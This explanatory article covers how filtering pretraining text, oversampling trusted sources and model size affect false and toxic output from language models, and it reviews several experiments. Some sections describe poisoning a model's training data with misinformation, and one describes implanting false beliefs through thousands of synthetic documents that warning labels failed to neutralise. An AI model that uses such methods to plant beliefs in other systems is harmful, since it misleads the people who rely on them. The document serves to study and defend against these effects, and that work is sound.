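# Filtering training text, oversampling curated text and limiting model size to reduce harmful output, and what each costs

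## How training text and model size shape what a language model says

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software produces text by picking one of those tokens, adding it to the text and running the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which developers build in two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus, most of it web pages. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, for example by training it on demonstrations of good answers or on people's preferences between answers.

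Web text contains falsehoods, abuse and dangerous instructions, and a model that predicts web text well can reproduce all three. Post-training removes some of this, but three other measures act earlier, on pretraining. Filtering removes documents or passages from the corpus before training starts. Oversampling shows the model a trusted source, such as an encyclopedia, more often than its share of the corpus would imply. Limiting model size means training a model with a small number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, suggested both filtering texts for accuracy and giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts.

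### Why a good predictor repeats false answers

Pretraining adjusts the parameters so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For each token in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and training lowers the average. Truth does not enter the formula. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer in circulation, and a fraction f of the corpus's answers to it are false. If the model gives the false answer a probability of q, its average loss on those answers is

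L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = f, so a perfect predictor gives the false answer exactly as often as the corpus does. With f at 30%, the lowest possible loss is 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that gave the true answer 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, because it would assign only 1% probability to the false answer, which appears 30% of the time.

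Real base models come fairly close to this ideal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low for some group of texts, rescaling them would lower the loss, so training should already have made the correction. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a consequence of the same reasoning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. The two figures matched well in base models that answered in a word or a sentence, but not after post-training or when the model was asked to reason step by step. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports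 that post-training worsens the match even where accuracy improves. The rule q = f applies to base models, and an assistant built on one may depart from it in either direction.

Success on trivia is only indirect evidence, since nobody counted the false answers in those models' corpora. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did control the count. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that a model matching frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model of 86 million parameters put 48.8% there, and larger models of up to 3 billion parameters stayed within a point of 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters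 rose to 59%. A popular misconception looks much more like the consistent rule than like the random slips, since many people write down the same wrong thing. For misconceptions, then, q = f seems about right, and for scattered mistakes it is somewhat too gloomy. (One other consistent rule in the same experiments did lose ground, with 55.6% going to the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.)

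The corpus-wide share is also only an average. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked which events certainly did or did not happen. About 2% of the mentions were certainly false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Because falsehoods cluster, a good predictor uses the surrounding text. It will give the false answer to a medical question a probability above f after a page of quack medicine and below f after a page of a pharmacology textbook.

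### Imitative falsehoods and errors of ignorance

A model can also give a false answer that hardly anyone ever wrote. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around common misconceptions, distinguishes these errors from imitative falsehoods, which a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. Its answer that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis was an imitative falsehood.

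A larger model predicts its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more of the misconceptions in that text. Lin and colleagues named the second tendency inverse scaling, and it is the only argument for using small models to reduce falsehoods. If a test mixes questions about misconceptions with questions like multiplication, scores can therefore rise or fall with model size, depending on the mixture.

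Filtering does not reduce errors of ignorance, which arise even when the training text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved that a base model whose probabilities match its corpus must invent some arbitrary facts, at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof gives no such reason to expect errors on facts that appear more often. A careless filter can therefore add errors of ignorance while it removes errors the model would have imitated. If it removes one of the only two pages that state a true fact, the model becomes liable to get that fact wrong. Kalai and colleagues class imitated errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training already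 removes some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so any benefit from changing the corpus has to be judged against that cheaper remedy.

### One example through all three measures

Take an invented question for which 30% of the corpus's answers are false. A filter catches a fraction c of the false answers and wrongly removes a fraction w of the true ones. The false share of what remains is

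f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w)]

With c at 90% and w at 5%, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.665), or about 4%. Oversampling keeps every false answer and shows the true ones k times as often, which gives

f / [f + k(1 − f)]

When k is 4, the result is 0.3 / (0.3 + 2.8), or about 10%. A developer can do both, and the effects multiply. The table adds a second question for which most of the corpus is wrong.

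| Measure | False share, starting from 30% | False share, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| Filter (catches 90%, wrongly removes 5%) | 4% | 14% |
| True answers shown four times as often | 10% | 27% |
| Both | 1% | 4% |

The two formulas are easier to compare as odds. The filter multiplies the odds of a false answer by (1 − c)/(1 − w), and oversampling divides them by k. With these numbers, the filter lowers the odds as much as showing true answers nine and a half times as often would.

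That is an optimistic estimate of how well a filter works, though. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, prompted GPT-4o to classify web pages and checked the results against 491 expert-labelled pages. The classifier caught 87% of harmful sexual pages but only 57% of pages in a category called ideological harm, which covers health disinformation and conspiracy theories. With 57% in the formula, the false share falls to 16% instead of 4%, which is worse than fourfold oversampling achieves. A filter can also remove harmless pages by mistake, most likely those that discuss harmful subjects neutrally, such as an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat. Such pages made up 3.4 to 10.6% of the three web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, while harmful pages made up 2.1 to 4.1%.

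The oversampling figure is also optimistic, because it assumes the developer can find and repeat every true answer. In practice, developers repeat sources, and a trusted source holds only some of the true answers. If it holds a tenth of them, showing it four times as often lowers the share of false answers only from 30% to about 25%.

A small model approximates whatever share the corpus has, whether or not anyone has filtered it. As a crude picture, suppose the model has learned the corpus's answers to a fraction a of questions like this one, and on the rest it produces something else, which is false at a rate g. Its overall false rate is

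a·f + (1 − a)·g

Suppose a is one half. If the model's other answers are vague but true, g is zero and the false rate falls from 30% to 15%. If they are confident inventions, g is one and the false rate rises to 65%. Filtering first would change these rates to about 2% and 52%. The false rate therefore depends heavily on what the model produces when it has not learned the answer, which size alone does not determine.

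Model size also affects whether oversampling works at all. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that mixed invented biographies into web text. A model of 410 million parameters memorised almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% or less of its training text, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. A model of 70 million parameters, trained with a 20% share, had still learned almost none after some 3,000 passes over each biography. The researchers argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers the loss most, and that below some threshold, storing a curated source lowers it less than storing other text. A modest amount of oversampling may therefore have no effect on a small model, although the formula predicts a steady gain.

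### When the software always picks the likeliest answer

These percentages assume that the software draws answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Many tests, including *TruthfulQA*, instead use greedy decoding, in which the software takes the most likely token at every step. If the true and false answers each have a single wording, a question with a 30% false share then never yields a false answer, so the filter can't improve the result. A question with a 60% false share yields a false answer every time, but either measure in the table brings that share below one half, which eliminates the false answers.

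Greedy decoding thus exaggerates the majority view in the corpus. Krestnikov found something similar when he varied the mixture. When a consistent false rule was behind 60% of the solutions, the model rated the false solution as more likely on 72% of problems. When the rule was behind 80%, it did so on 90%. A test that uses greedy decoding can therefore make a filter that cuts the false share from 55% to 45% appear to solve the problem, while showing no benefit from one that cuts it from 30% to 4%, because only the first filter changes which answer is in the majority.

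Wording also affects which response is most likely. Suppose the 70% of true answers divide evenly among three phrasings that start with different words, while the false answer is a slogan that everyone writes the same way. Each true phrasing then has a probability of about 23%, so the slogan is the most likely response at 30%. If errors are instead spread across many different answers, the correct answer can be the most likely response with well under half of the probability.

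### Harms and costs

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early argument for curated corpora and against ever larger models. The largest models had grown from 8.3 billion parameters in 2019 to 1.6 trillion in early 2021, and training sets had grown with them. Bender and colleagues argued that large, uncurated web corpora overrepresent dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, and that nobody can document such corpora after the fact. They recommended that developers choose what to include instead of removing the worst text afterwards, and that they collect only as much text as they can document. They objected to larger models because of the energy use, the financial cost, and the research effort spent on raising benchmark scores, which might be better used elsewhere. They also criticized crude filtering. One widely used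 corpus excluded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, and they warned that this would suppress writing by LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues drew on existing studies and trained no models, so they gave reasons to expect curation to reduce harm but did not estimate by how much.

Later experiments have produced estimates for four kinds of harm, of which falsehood is the central one here. Toxicity is rude, abusive, explicit or threatening language, usually as scored by an automatic classifier. Dangerous knowledge is information that could help someone cause serious injury, for instance with a biological weapon. Misaligned behaviour goes against the intentions of a model's developers, such as deceiving its users. Most of the direct evidence on changing the training text concerns the last three. The arithmetic above applies to them only loosely, since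 a recipe for a pathogen has no competing "true" alternative.

Any reduction in harm has to be weighed against several drawbacks. The most familiar is lower accuracy on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers also report cross-entropy loss on ordinary text, but a rise in that loss is ambiguous. In the example, a model that learned the filtered share of 4% would have a loss of 0.97 on the original corpus, compared with the lowest possible loss of 0.61, because it had stopped predicting falsehoods. Informativeness also matters, because Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful but useless.

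A model that has seen little abuse or misinformation may be worse at recognising it, which matters if the model will be used for moderation. It may also respond differently to post-training, and a less harmful base model is of little use if the assistant built on it is harder to steer. Filters can delete some groups' writing more than others', as Bender and colleagues feared, and this will not show up in an average score. The measures also affect compute differently. A filtering classifier has to be run on the whole corpus, repeated text takes up training steps that new text could have used, and a small model needs less compute to train and run.

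## Removing false text: medical misinformation in small doses

In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into a language model's training corpus, so that it made up 0.001% of the whole, or one token in 100,000. Prompts meant to draw out bad advice then produced 4.8% more harmful answers, as Artsi, Sorin and colleagues report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), a review of the obstacles to using language models in medicine. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. (The review does not state whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.)

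The rise in harmful answers is modest, and the benchmark result makes a filter even harder to justify. A developer who compared models trained on the contaminated corpus and a clean one, using only the usual tests, would see no reason to clean the corpus. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore argues that benchmark scores cannot be the main signal of safety in medicine.

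### Why one token in 100,000 can matter

The false share that a model reproduces is the share among the corpus's answers to one particular question, so the size of the rest of the corpus is irrelevant. Let s be the share of the corpus that is false text about some topic, and t the share that is true text about it. The false share on that topic is

f = s / (s + t)

Suppose that accurate text about one vaccine makes up 0.004% of a corpus. Adding false text about that vaccine equal to 0.001% of the corpus gives an f of 20%, and the other 99.995% of the corpus does not affect f. The same amount of false text gives an f of 0.25% for a topic that takes up 0.4% of the corpus, and 91% for a rare disease that takes up 0.0001%. These figures are invented and do not predict the 4.8%, which also depends on what the prompts asked, but they show how so small a dose could have any effect.

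A filter's average performance is a poor guide to its value. It might catch 99% of the false text in a corpus and still miss everything about that one vaccine, leaving f at 20%. Its developer would have to measure how much it catches on each topic, including topics that few people write about.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In a corpus where one page in 100,000 is false, a filter that catches 90% of false pages and wrongly removes 5% of sound ones would discard more than 5,500 sound pages for every false page it caught. On the pages about the vaccine alone, a fifth of which are false, the same filter would remove 18 false pages and four sound ones out of every hundred. A sensible filter for misinformation would therefore first use a fast classifier to find the pages on a sensitive topic, then run a slower, more careful check on only those pages. The first step is fairly easy because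 pages about vaccines use much the same vocabulary whether or not they are accurate.

### How answers follow the ratio of false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, set the share of false text on each topic, whereas Alber and colleagues set its share of the whole corpus. They continued pretraining four of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for one epoch solely on text about 52 questions. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal. The texts imitated news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, academic writing and social media, and the researchers varied the proportion that gave the wrong answer.

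Between a quarter and a third of the models' answers matched neither version, whatever the proportion. The last column of the table excludes these answers, assuming they make up 30% of the total in every case, so that the results can be compared with the rule that a model repeats a falsehood at the rate found in its training text.

| False share of the training text | Answers giving the false version | As a share of answers giving either version (approximate) |
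|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The rule holds up rather well, given that these models had already learned the correct answers in their original pretraining. That knowledge probably explains why the figures at 50% and above fall slightly short. But concrete facts that the models had seen frequently shifted further towards the false version than specialised or dated ones did.

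Reducing the share of false text on a topic from 50% to 10% removes about three quarters of the false answers, while reducing it from 100% to 90% removes few, if any. To get from 50% to 10% without losing any true text, a filter has to catch 89% of the false pages. The classifier that Mendu and colleagues tested caught 57% of such pages, which would only bring the share down to 30%.

The averages don't show that a model's preference on an individual answer usually stayed the same over a long stretch of training and then switched quickly to the false version. The experiment probably makes the models look more impressionable than they would be in ordinary pretraining, because the false text came last and no unrelated text was mixed in with it. Churina and colleagues have shown how a ratio affects a model during an update, and developers often update models on newer text. The same ratio might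 have less effect if it were spread through a full pretraining run.

### From answers to decisions

A false answer to a quiz question does little harm by itself. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined whether false training text also affects decisions that depend on the fact. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements that named the wrong capital for a country, such as Berlin for France. They trained a control version of each model on the same number of statements with the right capital. After 1,000 statements per country, the models trained on false statements rated the wrong capital as more likely than the right one in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests.

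The decision was a guessing game in which a program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. Its only clues were the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program always picked the card that best fit the answers, so any difference in the picks came from the model's answers. The table gives four of the eight models from Tian and Rizoiu.

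| Model | Wrong capital preferred when asked directly, after false training | Wrong capital picked in the game, after true → false training | Right capital picked in the game, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

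Across all eight models, false training raised picks of the wrong capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The increase was small partly because the game's seven questions overlap enough for the program to correct one wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answers fit the false one only 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27 to 29% after true training. A model can apparently complete "The capital of France is" with Berlin and still answer most other questions as if the capital were Paris.

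The right-hand column fell in every model, by up to 26 points, and by more than the wrong capital gained, so these results don't show that false text does less damage than a quiz suggests. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match can be a third city. A quiz also misses some of the harm. After half as many false statements, a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters still preferred the right capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases produced 12 of the 18 games in which the pick switched from the right capital to the false one. Between two models with only truthful training, the pick differed in this way in one or two games on average.

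Later training on the correct facts restored the models' direct answers but not their decisions. This result favors removing false text before training over correcting it afterwards, although it comes from one artificial task. Benchmarks were again a poor way to detect the harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, a model trained on false statements about capitals scored 4.39 points below the original, but training on true statements about capitals lowered the score nearly as much. The difference between the two was 0.31 points, well within chance.

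### The number and the story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts falsely reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related matters, and had charged 24 with allegedly lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained separate copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions and on neutral text, with three training runs for each. They then gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings.

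The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson. The claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine. The 15 answers were spread unevenly over the three training runs (five, two and eight), so the exact rate is uncertain, but neither control produced more than one such answer in any run.

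The wording of the posts mattered more than the figure. The models often repeated the story of the arrests without the inflated number, and in a further experiment the misleading wording led them to make the claim even when the posts gave the correct count of 24. A filter that checks facts one at a time would pass the number 183, because it appears in the police's own statement, and correcting it to 24 would leave the misleading wording in place.

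### What a filter would have to recognise

Alber and colleagues, Churina and colleagues, and Tian and Rizoiu all added false text to a model's training data. None of them removed the misinformation from an ordinary web corpus and trained a model on the rest. Their results measure the benefit of a filter only if removing false text undoes the effect of adding it. They also don't measure how much true text a real filter would remove, which depends on how the filter recognises a falsehood.

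Filters for abuse can rely partly on vocabulary, and a filter against dangerous biology can remove the whole topic. A misinformation filter has to keep the topic but remove false claims about it, which use the same words as true ones. Churina and colleagues point out that existing filters are designed to catch spam or toxicity, not plausible statements that contradict established facts.

Filtering by source takes the least work. A developer can drop sites with a record of false health claims, or keep only sites with editors, which requires one decision per site instead of one per sentence. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the corpus that Alber's team examined came from unmoderated web sources. But excluding all such sources would also remove patients' accounts of side effects, questions in everyday language, and a great deal of accurate advice. If a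 forum is wrong in one post out of ten, dropping it removes nine accurate posts for each false one. The errors in edited sources would stay, and would make up a larger share of the remaining text.

Checking each claim is more precise in principle. Alber's team built such a check for a model's answers, using biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about 80% of the answers it flagged were in fact harmful. (Artsi and colleagues give 81.3% for the second figure, but their own combined score implies 80.3%.)

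Those figures would not hold for a training corpus, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how much of the text is harmful. If half of the tested answers were harmful, the check must also have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If a tenth were harmful, it flagged about 2.5%. Either rate may be tolerable for answers, since a hospital can pass a flagged answer to a doctor. Applied to training text, the higher rate would delete nearly a quarter of the sound medical writing to remove a small amount of misinformation. The database would also lack many true statements, so a filter that removed whatever it could not confirm would delete the rare facts that a model is already most likely to get wrong.

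Debunkings are an obvious source of false alarms, because an article explaining that a vaccine does not cause some illness usually repeats the claim, often in the headline. The filter that lowered the false share from 30% to 4% in the earlier example wrongly removed only 5% of the true answers. If it removed half of them because they quote the myth to refute it, the false share would be 8%. If it could not distinguish assertions from refutations and removed 90% of both, the false share would still be 30%, and the model would have only a tenth as much text to learn the right answer from.

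Fiction also contains many untrue statements, but there is less reason to remove it, because it seems not to do the damage that falsehoods in the form of a textbook or news report do. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared the probability that a model assigned to the word "real" for 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite. An ordinary model separated the two groups well, although its training text must have included many stories. After further training on thousands of documents that presented one false fact as true, models lost much of that ability, while their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed the same.

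The accepted view of a medical claim can also change. *HealthContradict*, a study of conflicting biomedical evidence, notes that medical knowledge and misinformation both change quickly, especially in a health crisis, and that two sources can contradict each other on the same claim. In the early 1980s, a filter that checked claims against textbooks would have removed the correct suggestion that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Filtering requires a decision on every open dispute, and the model reflects that decision until somebody retrains it. This hardly matters for settled questions, such as whether vaccines contain microchips, but it could matter a good deal for a new drug or virus, where people most want to limit misinformation.

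### Keeping false text with a warning

Because deletion has these drawbacks, a developer might prefer to keep doubtful documents and put a warning at the top of each. The model could still learn what people believe, and would be better able to recognise a myth when a user repeats it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach in *Believe It or Not*, and the warnings mostly failed.

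The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, on one set of synthetic documents at a time. Another model had written the 40,000 documents in each set, which described a world where one false claim was true, and the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible (a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league) to absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). After training, the model usually gave answers consistent with the false claim, including in indirect tasks such as writing software for an oven after training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. It also usually kept giving answers consistent with the more plausible claims when another model argued against them.

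The researchers then repeated the training with a sentence at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which statements were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. The model could read the warnings, since it easily identified such a document as false when asked whether it was trustworthy.

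A likely explanation is that the cross-entropy loss treats the text under a warning like any other text. A model could learn to produce the false claim only after a warning, but training pushes it to do so only if other documents give the true answer without one. Here the training data had no such documents. Labels might work better in pretraining, where the model would see many thousands of true pages without a warning and false pages with one. Slocum and colleagues have shown that a warning is not enough in a short, late stage of training, and anyone who proposes labels for pretraining would need to show that the outcome differs there.

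One variant did prevent the false belief. The researchers turned the documents into chats that each began with an instruction to pretend that a stated set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but did not change its ordinary answers. Adding the same instruction to documents reduced belief but did not eliminate it. A developer would therefore have to rewrite false web pages as role-play chats, which is much more work than adding a label.

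When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, belief in the claims stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower it on some tests. Developers therefore can't assume that a false claim will have less effect in training just because it comes from a disreputable website.

Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the absurd claims needed more. If pretraining has a similar threshold, a filter would only have to remove enough false pages to stay under it. Among models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones took up the false claims at least as readily as the smaller ones, but the smaller ones took them up too.

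### Claims that appear after training

Filtering can only remove text that exists when training starts. Chatbots now often search the web before they answer, and the text they find enters the prompt without passing through the training filter. This problem is older than chatbots. Tian and Rizoiu recall that Amazon opened an inquiry in 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers taken from misleading web pages.

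Two tests from August 2026 give some idea of how current products handle false claims. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines. Huo reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal quarrels. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the claims.

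The results may differ because of the age of the claims. State propaganda that has circulated for years has attracted many refutations, which can appear in a model's training data or in search results. Full Fact asked about some claims before it had published anything on them, when few corrections may have been available. Chatbots still gave some false answers after its articles were published, so the existence of a correction is evidently not enough. Neither test separates what a chatbot had learned in training from what it had just read, and neither can show how much a cleaner corpus would have helped.

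Developers can apply the same source lists to search results as to training text, with the same risk of excluding sound pages. A check on the finished answer, like the one Alber's team built, works wherever the falsehood came from. But it depends on a database that already covers the subject, and a rumour that started this week will not be in it.

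## Removing toxic text: 28 models and whose writing the filters delete

Researchers have tested the filtering of toxic text directly, which they have not done for medical misinformation, by comparing a model trained on a filtered version of an ordinary web corpus with one trained on the whole corpus. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, in what was then the largest public experiment on the choice of pretraining text. The models are old and small by current standards, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute scores. The training text came from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a 2019 crawl of the web, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code.

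### How the filters sorted pages

The toxicity filter used Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on forum comments. People had rated the comments for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1 to estimate the probability that it is toxic, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a nastier text. Longpre and colleagues removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained a new model for each threshold. The loosest, 0.95, removed 2% of C4, and the strictest, 0.3, removed 39%.

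Google had already used the quality classifier for its PaLM and GLaM models. The classifier uses the words in a document, ignoring their order, to estimate how closely the document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Scores range from near 0 for a close resemblance to near 1 for a poor one, so this filter also removes documents above its threshold. "Quality" here means only that a page reads like edited prose, so a page that scores well can still be false or abusive.

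Longpre and colleagues also ran each filter in reverse. One inverse filter deleted the least toxic 8% of C4, and another deleted the 27% that scored best for quality. Filtering makes a corpus both smaller and cleaner, so if a model gets worse afterward, either change could be the cause. The inverse filters help separate the two because they also shrink the corpus but leave the remaining text more toxic or lower in quality on average.

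### What changed in the models

After pretraining, the researchers trained each model further on question answering and scored it on about 30 datasets. They measured toxic output without further training. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompt if at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They also trained each model to recognise toxic text and scored it on four test sets. The table gives some of the C4 results, with changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

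| Removed from C4 | Share kept | Question answering | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | – | 41.8% | – |
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | 40.3% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | 34.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | 30.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | 19.8% | −5.2% |
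| Least toxic pages (inverse) | 92% | +1.7% | 49.6% | +1.4% |
| Lowest quality, score above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | 46.0% | −0.1% |
| Lowest quality, score above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | 44.7% | +1.8% |
| Highest quality (inverse) | 73% | −3.1% | 44.3% | −0.9% |

At its strictest threshold, the toxicity filter halved the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic output. On prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2%. Question answering got slightly worse, and the decline grew steadily as the filter became stricter. False output also increased slightly, because the models gave more wrong or incomplete answers. The quality filter improved the answers but increased toxic output.

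Models trained on heavily filtered text were also worse at recognising abuse, even though the researchers had trained all of them for that task. At the strictest threshold, most of the loss was on two sets of deliberately difficult hate speech, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On the other two sets, the model lost less than two points. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to keep toxic text so that models learn to recognise abuse, and to reduce toxic output in later stages. Experiments with text from 4chan have since extended this idea.

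They suggested that question answering might have weakened simply because filtering removed training data. But all the large models trained for the same 88,064 steps, so a model with a filtered corpus trained on as much text as the others, with more of it repeated. The inverse filter also counts against this explanation. It removed 8% of C4 and improved the answers, while a toxicity threshold of 0.9 removed only 5% and made them slightly worse. A model evidently learns less from the pages that Perspective rates as least toxic than from the pages it rates as toxic.

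The experiment also included the word blocklist that C4's creators used, which deletes any document containing a listed word. On C4, the blocklist removed 21% of the data and lowered toxic output by 26%, averaged over three tests. Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% of the data and lowered toxic output by 24%. Results on the Pile were similar, so a classifier removes less text than a word list for about the same benefit.

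### Why "quality" and "harmless" come apart

Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than the rest, and were 2.5 times as long as other documents in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. Books explain some of this, because the Pile's books had more profanity and sexual content than its other sources but also long, well-edited sentences. A quality filter can leave toxic text as a larger share of the corpus, because much of what it removes is harmless, such as advertisements and repetitive boilerplate.

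In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters, including two quality classifiers, on web pages from 2024. The classifier that used Wikipedia as its model of good text removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the remaining text rose by at least 6%. The other classifier, which used web pages recommended by Reddit users as its model, removed 45% of sentences and kept 69% of the flagged ones, which raised their share by about 26%.

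A higher concentration of toxic text can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output in the 2023 experiment. Part of the pattern may be noise, since Longpre and colleagues list the unfiltered C4 model's scores twice, and its toxic share on the prompts about identity groups is 3.9% in one list and 3.4% in the other. Averaged over three tests, the quality filters raised toxic output by 7 to 11% relative to the lower figure, but only by about 3 to 6% relative to the higher one.

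The gains in question answering did not follow the quality scores either. Scientific and medical papers got low scores because they don't read much like Wikipedia or a novel, yet questions on academic and biomedical subjects gained most from the filter, at about 6% with the loosest threshold. Questions about books got worse at every threshold, even though books were among the texts the classifier had learned to prefer. Longpre and colleagues have no full explanation for this and recommend using more than one measure of quality. (Whether a quality filter still helps when developers have far more compute is a separate matter.)

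### Removing whole sources

A developer can leave out a whole source instead of scoring pages. Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a model without each group. Removing the four groups in the table had the largest effects on toxic output. OpenWeb consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and Common Crawl is a general sample of the web.

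| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Question answering | Toxic output, average of three tests | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +4.2% | −0.4% |

Leaving out books reduces toxic output, but with a larger loss in recognition than filtering at a toxicity threshold of 0.9, which removed less than 3% of the Pile and reduced toxic output by 9.2%. Unlike a rule that excludes a whole source, the filter can delete a violent or obscene book and keep the others.

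The result for Wikipedia is plausible, since its articles contain about half as much profanity as the average document in the Pile, but the evidence is thin. Most of the increase came from harmless prompts, where the share with a toxic continuation rose from 45.4 to 49.4%. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 44.4% instead of 45.4% for the full Pile, so the four-point rise is probably more than noise, though a one-point difference would mean little. The evidence that removing books reduces toxic output is weaker still. About two thirds of that reduction came from the prompts about identity groups, where the toxic share fell from 4.6 to 4.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points on each figure.

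### How far to trust these numbers

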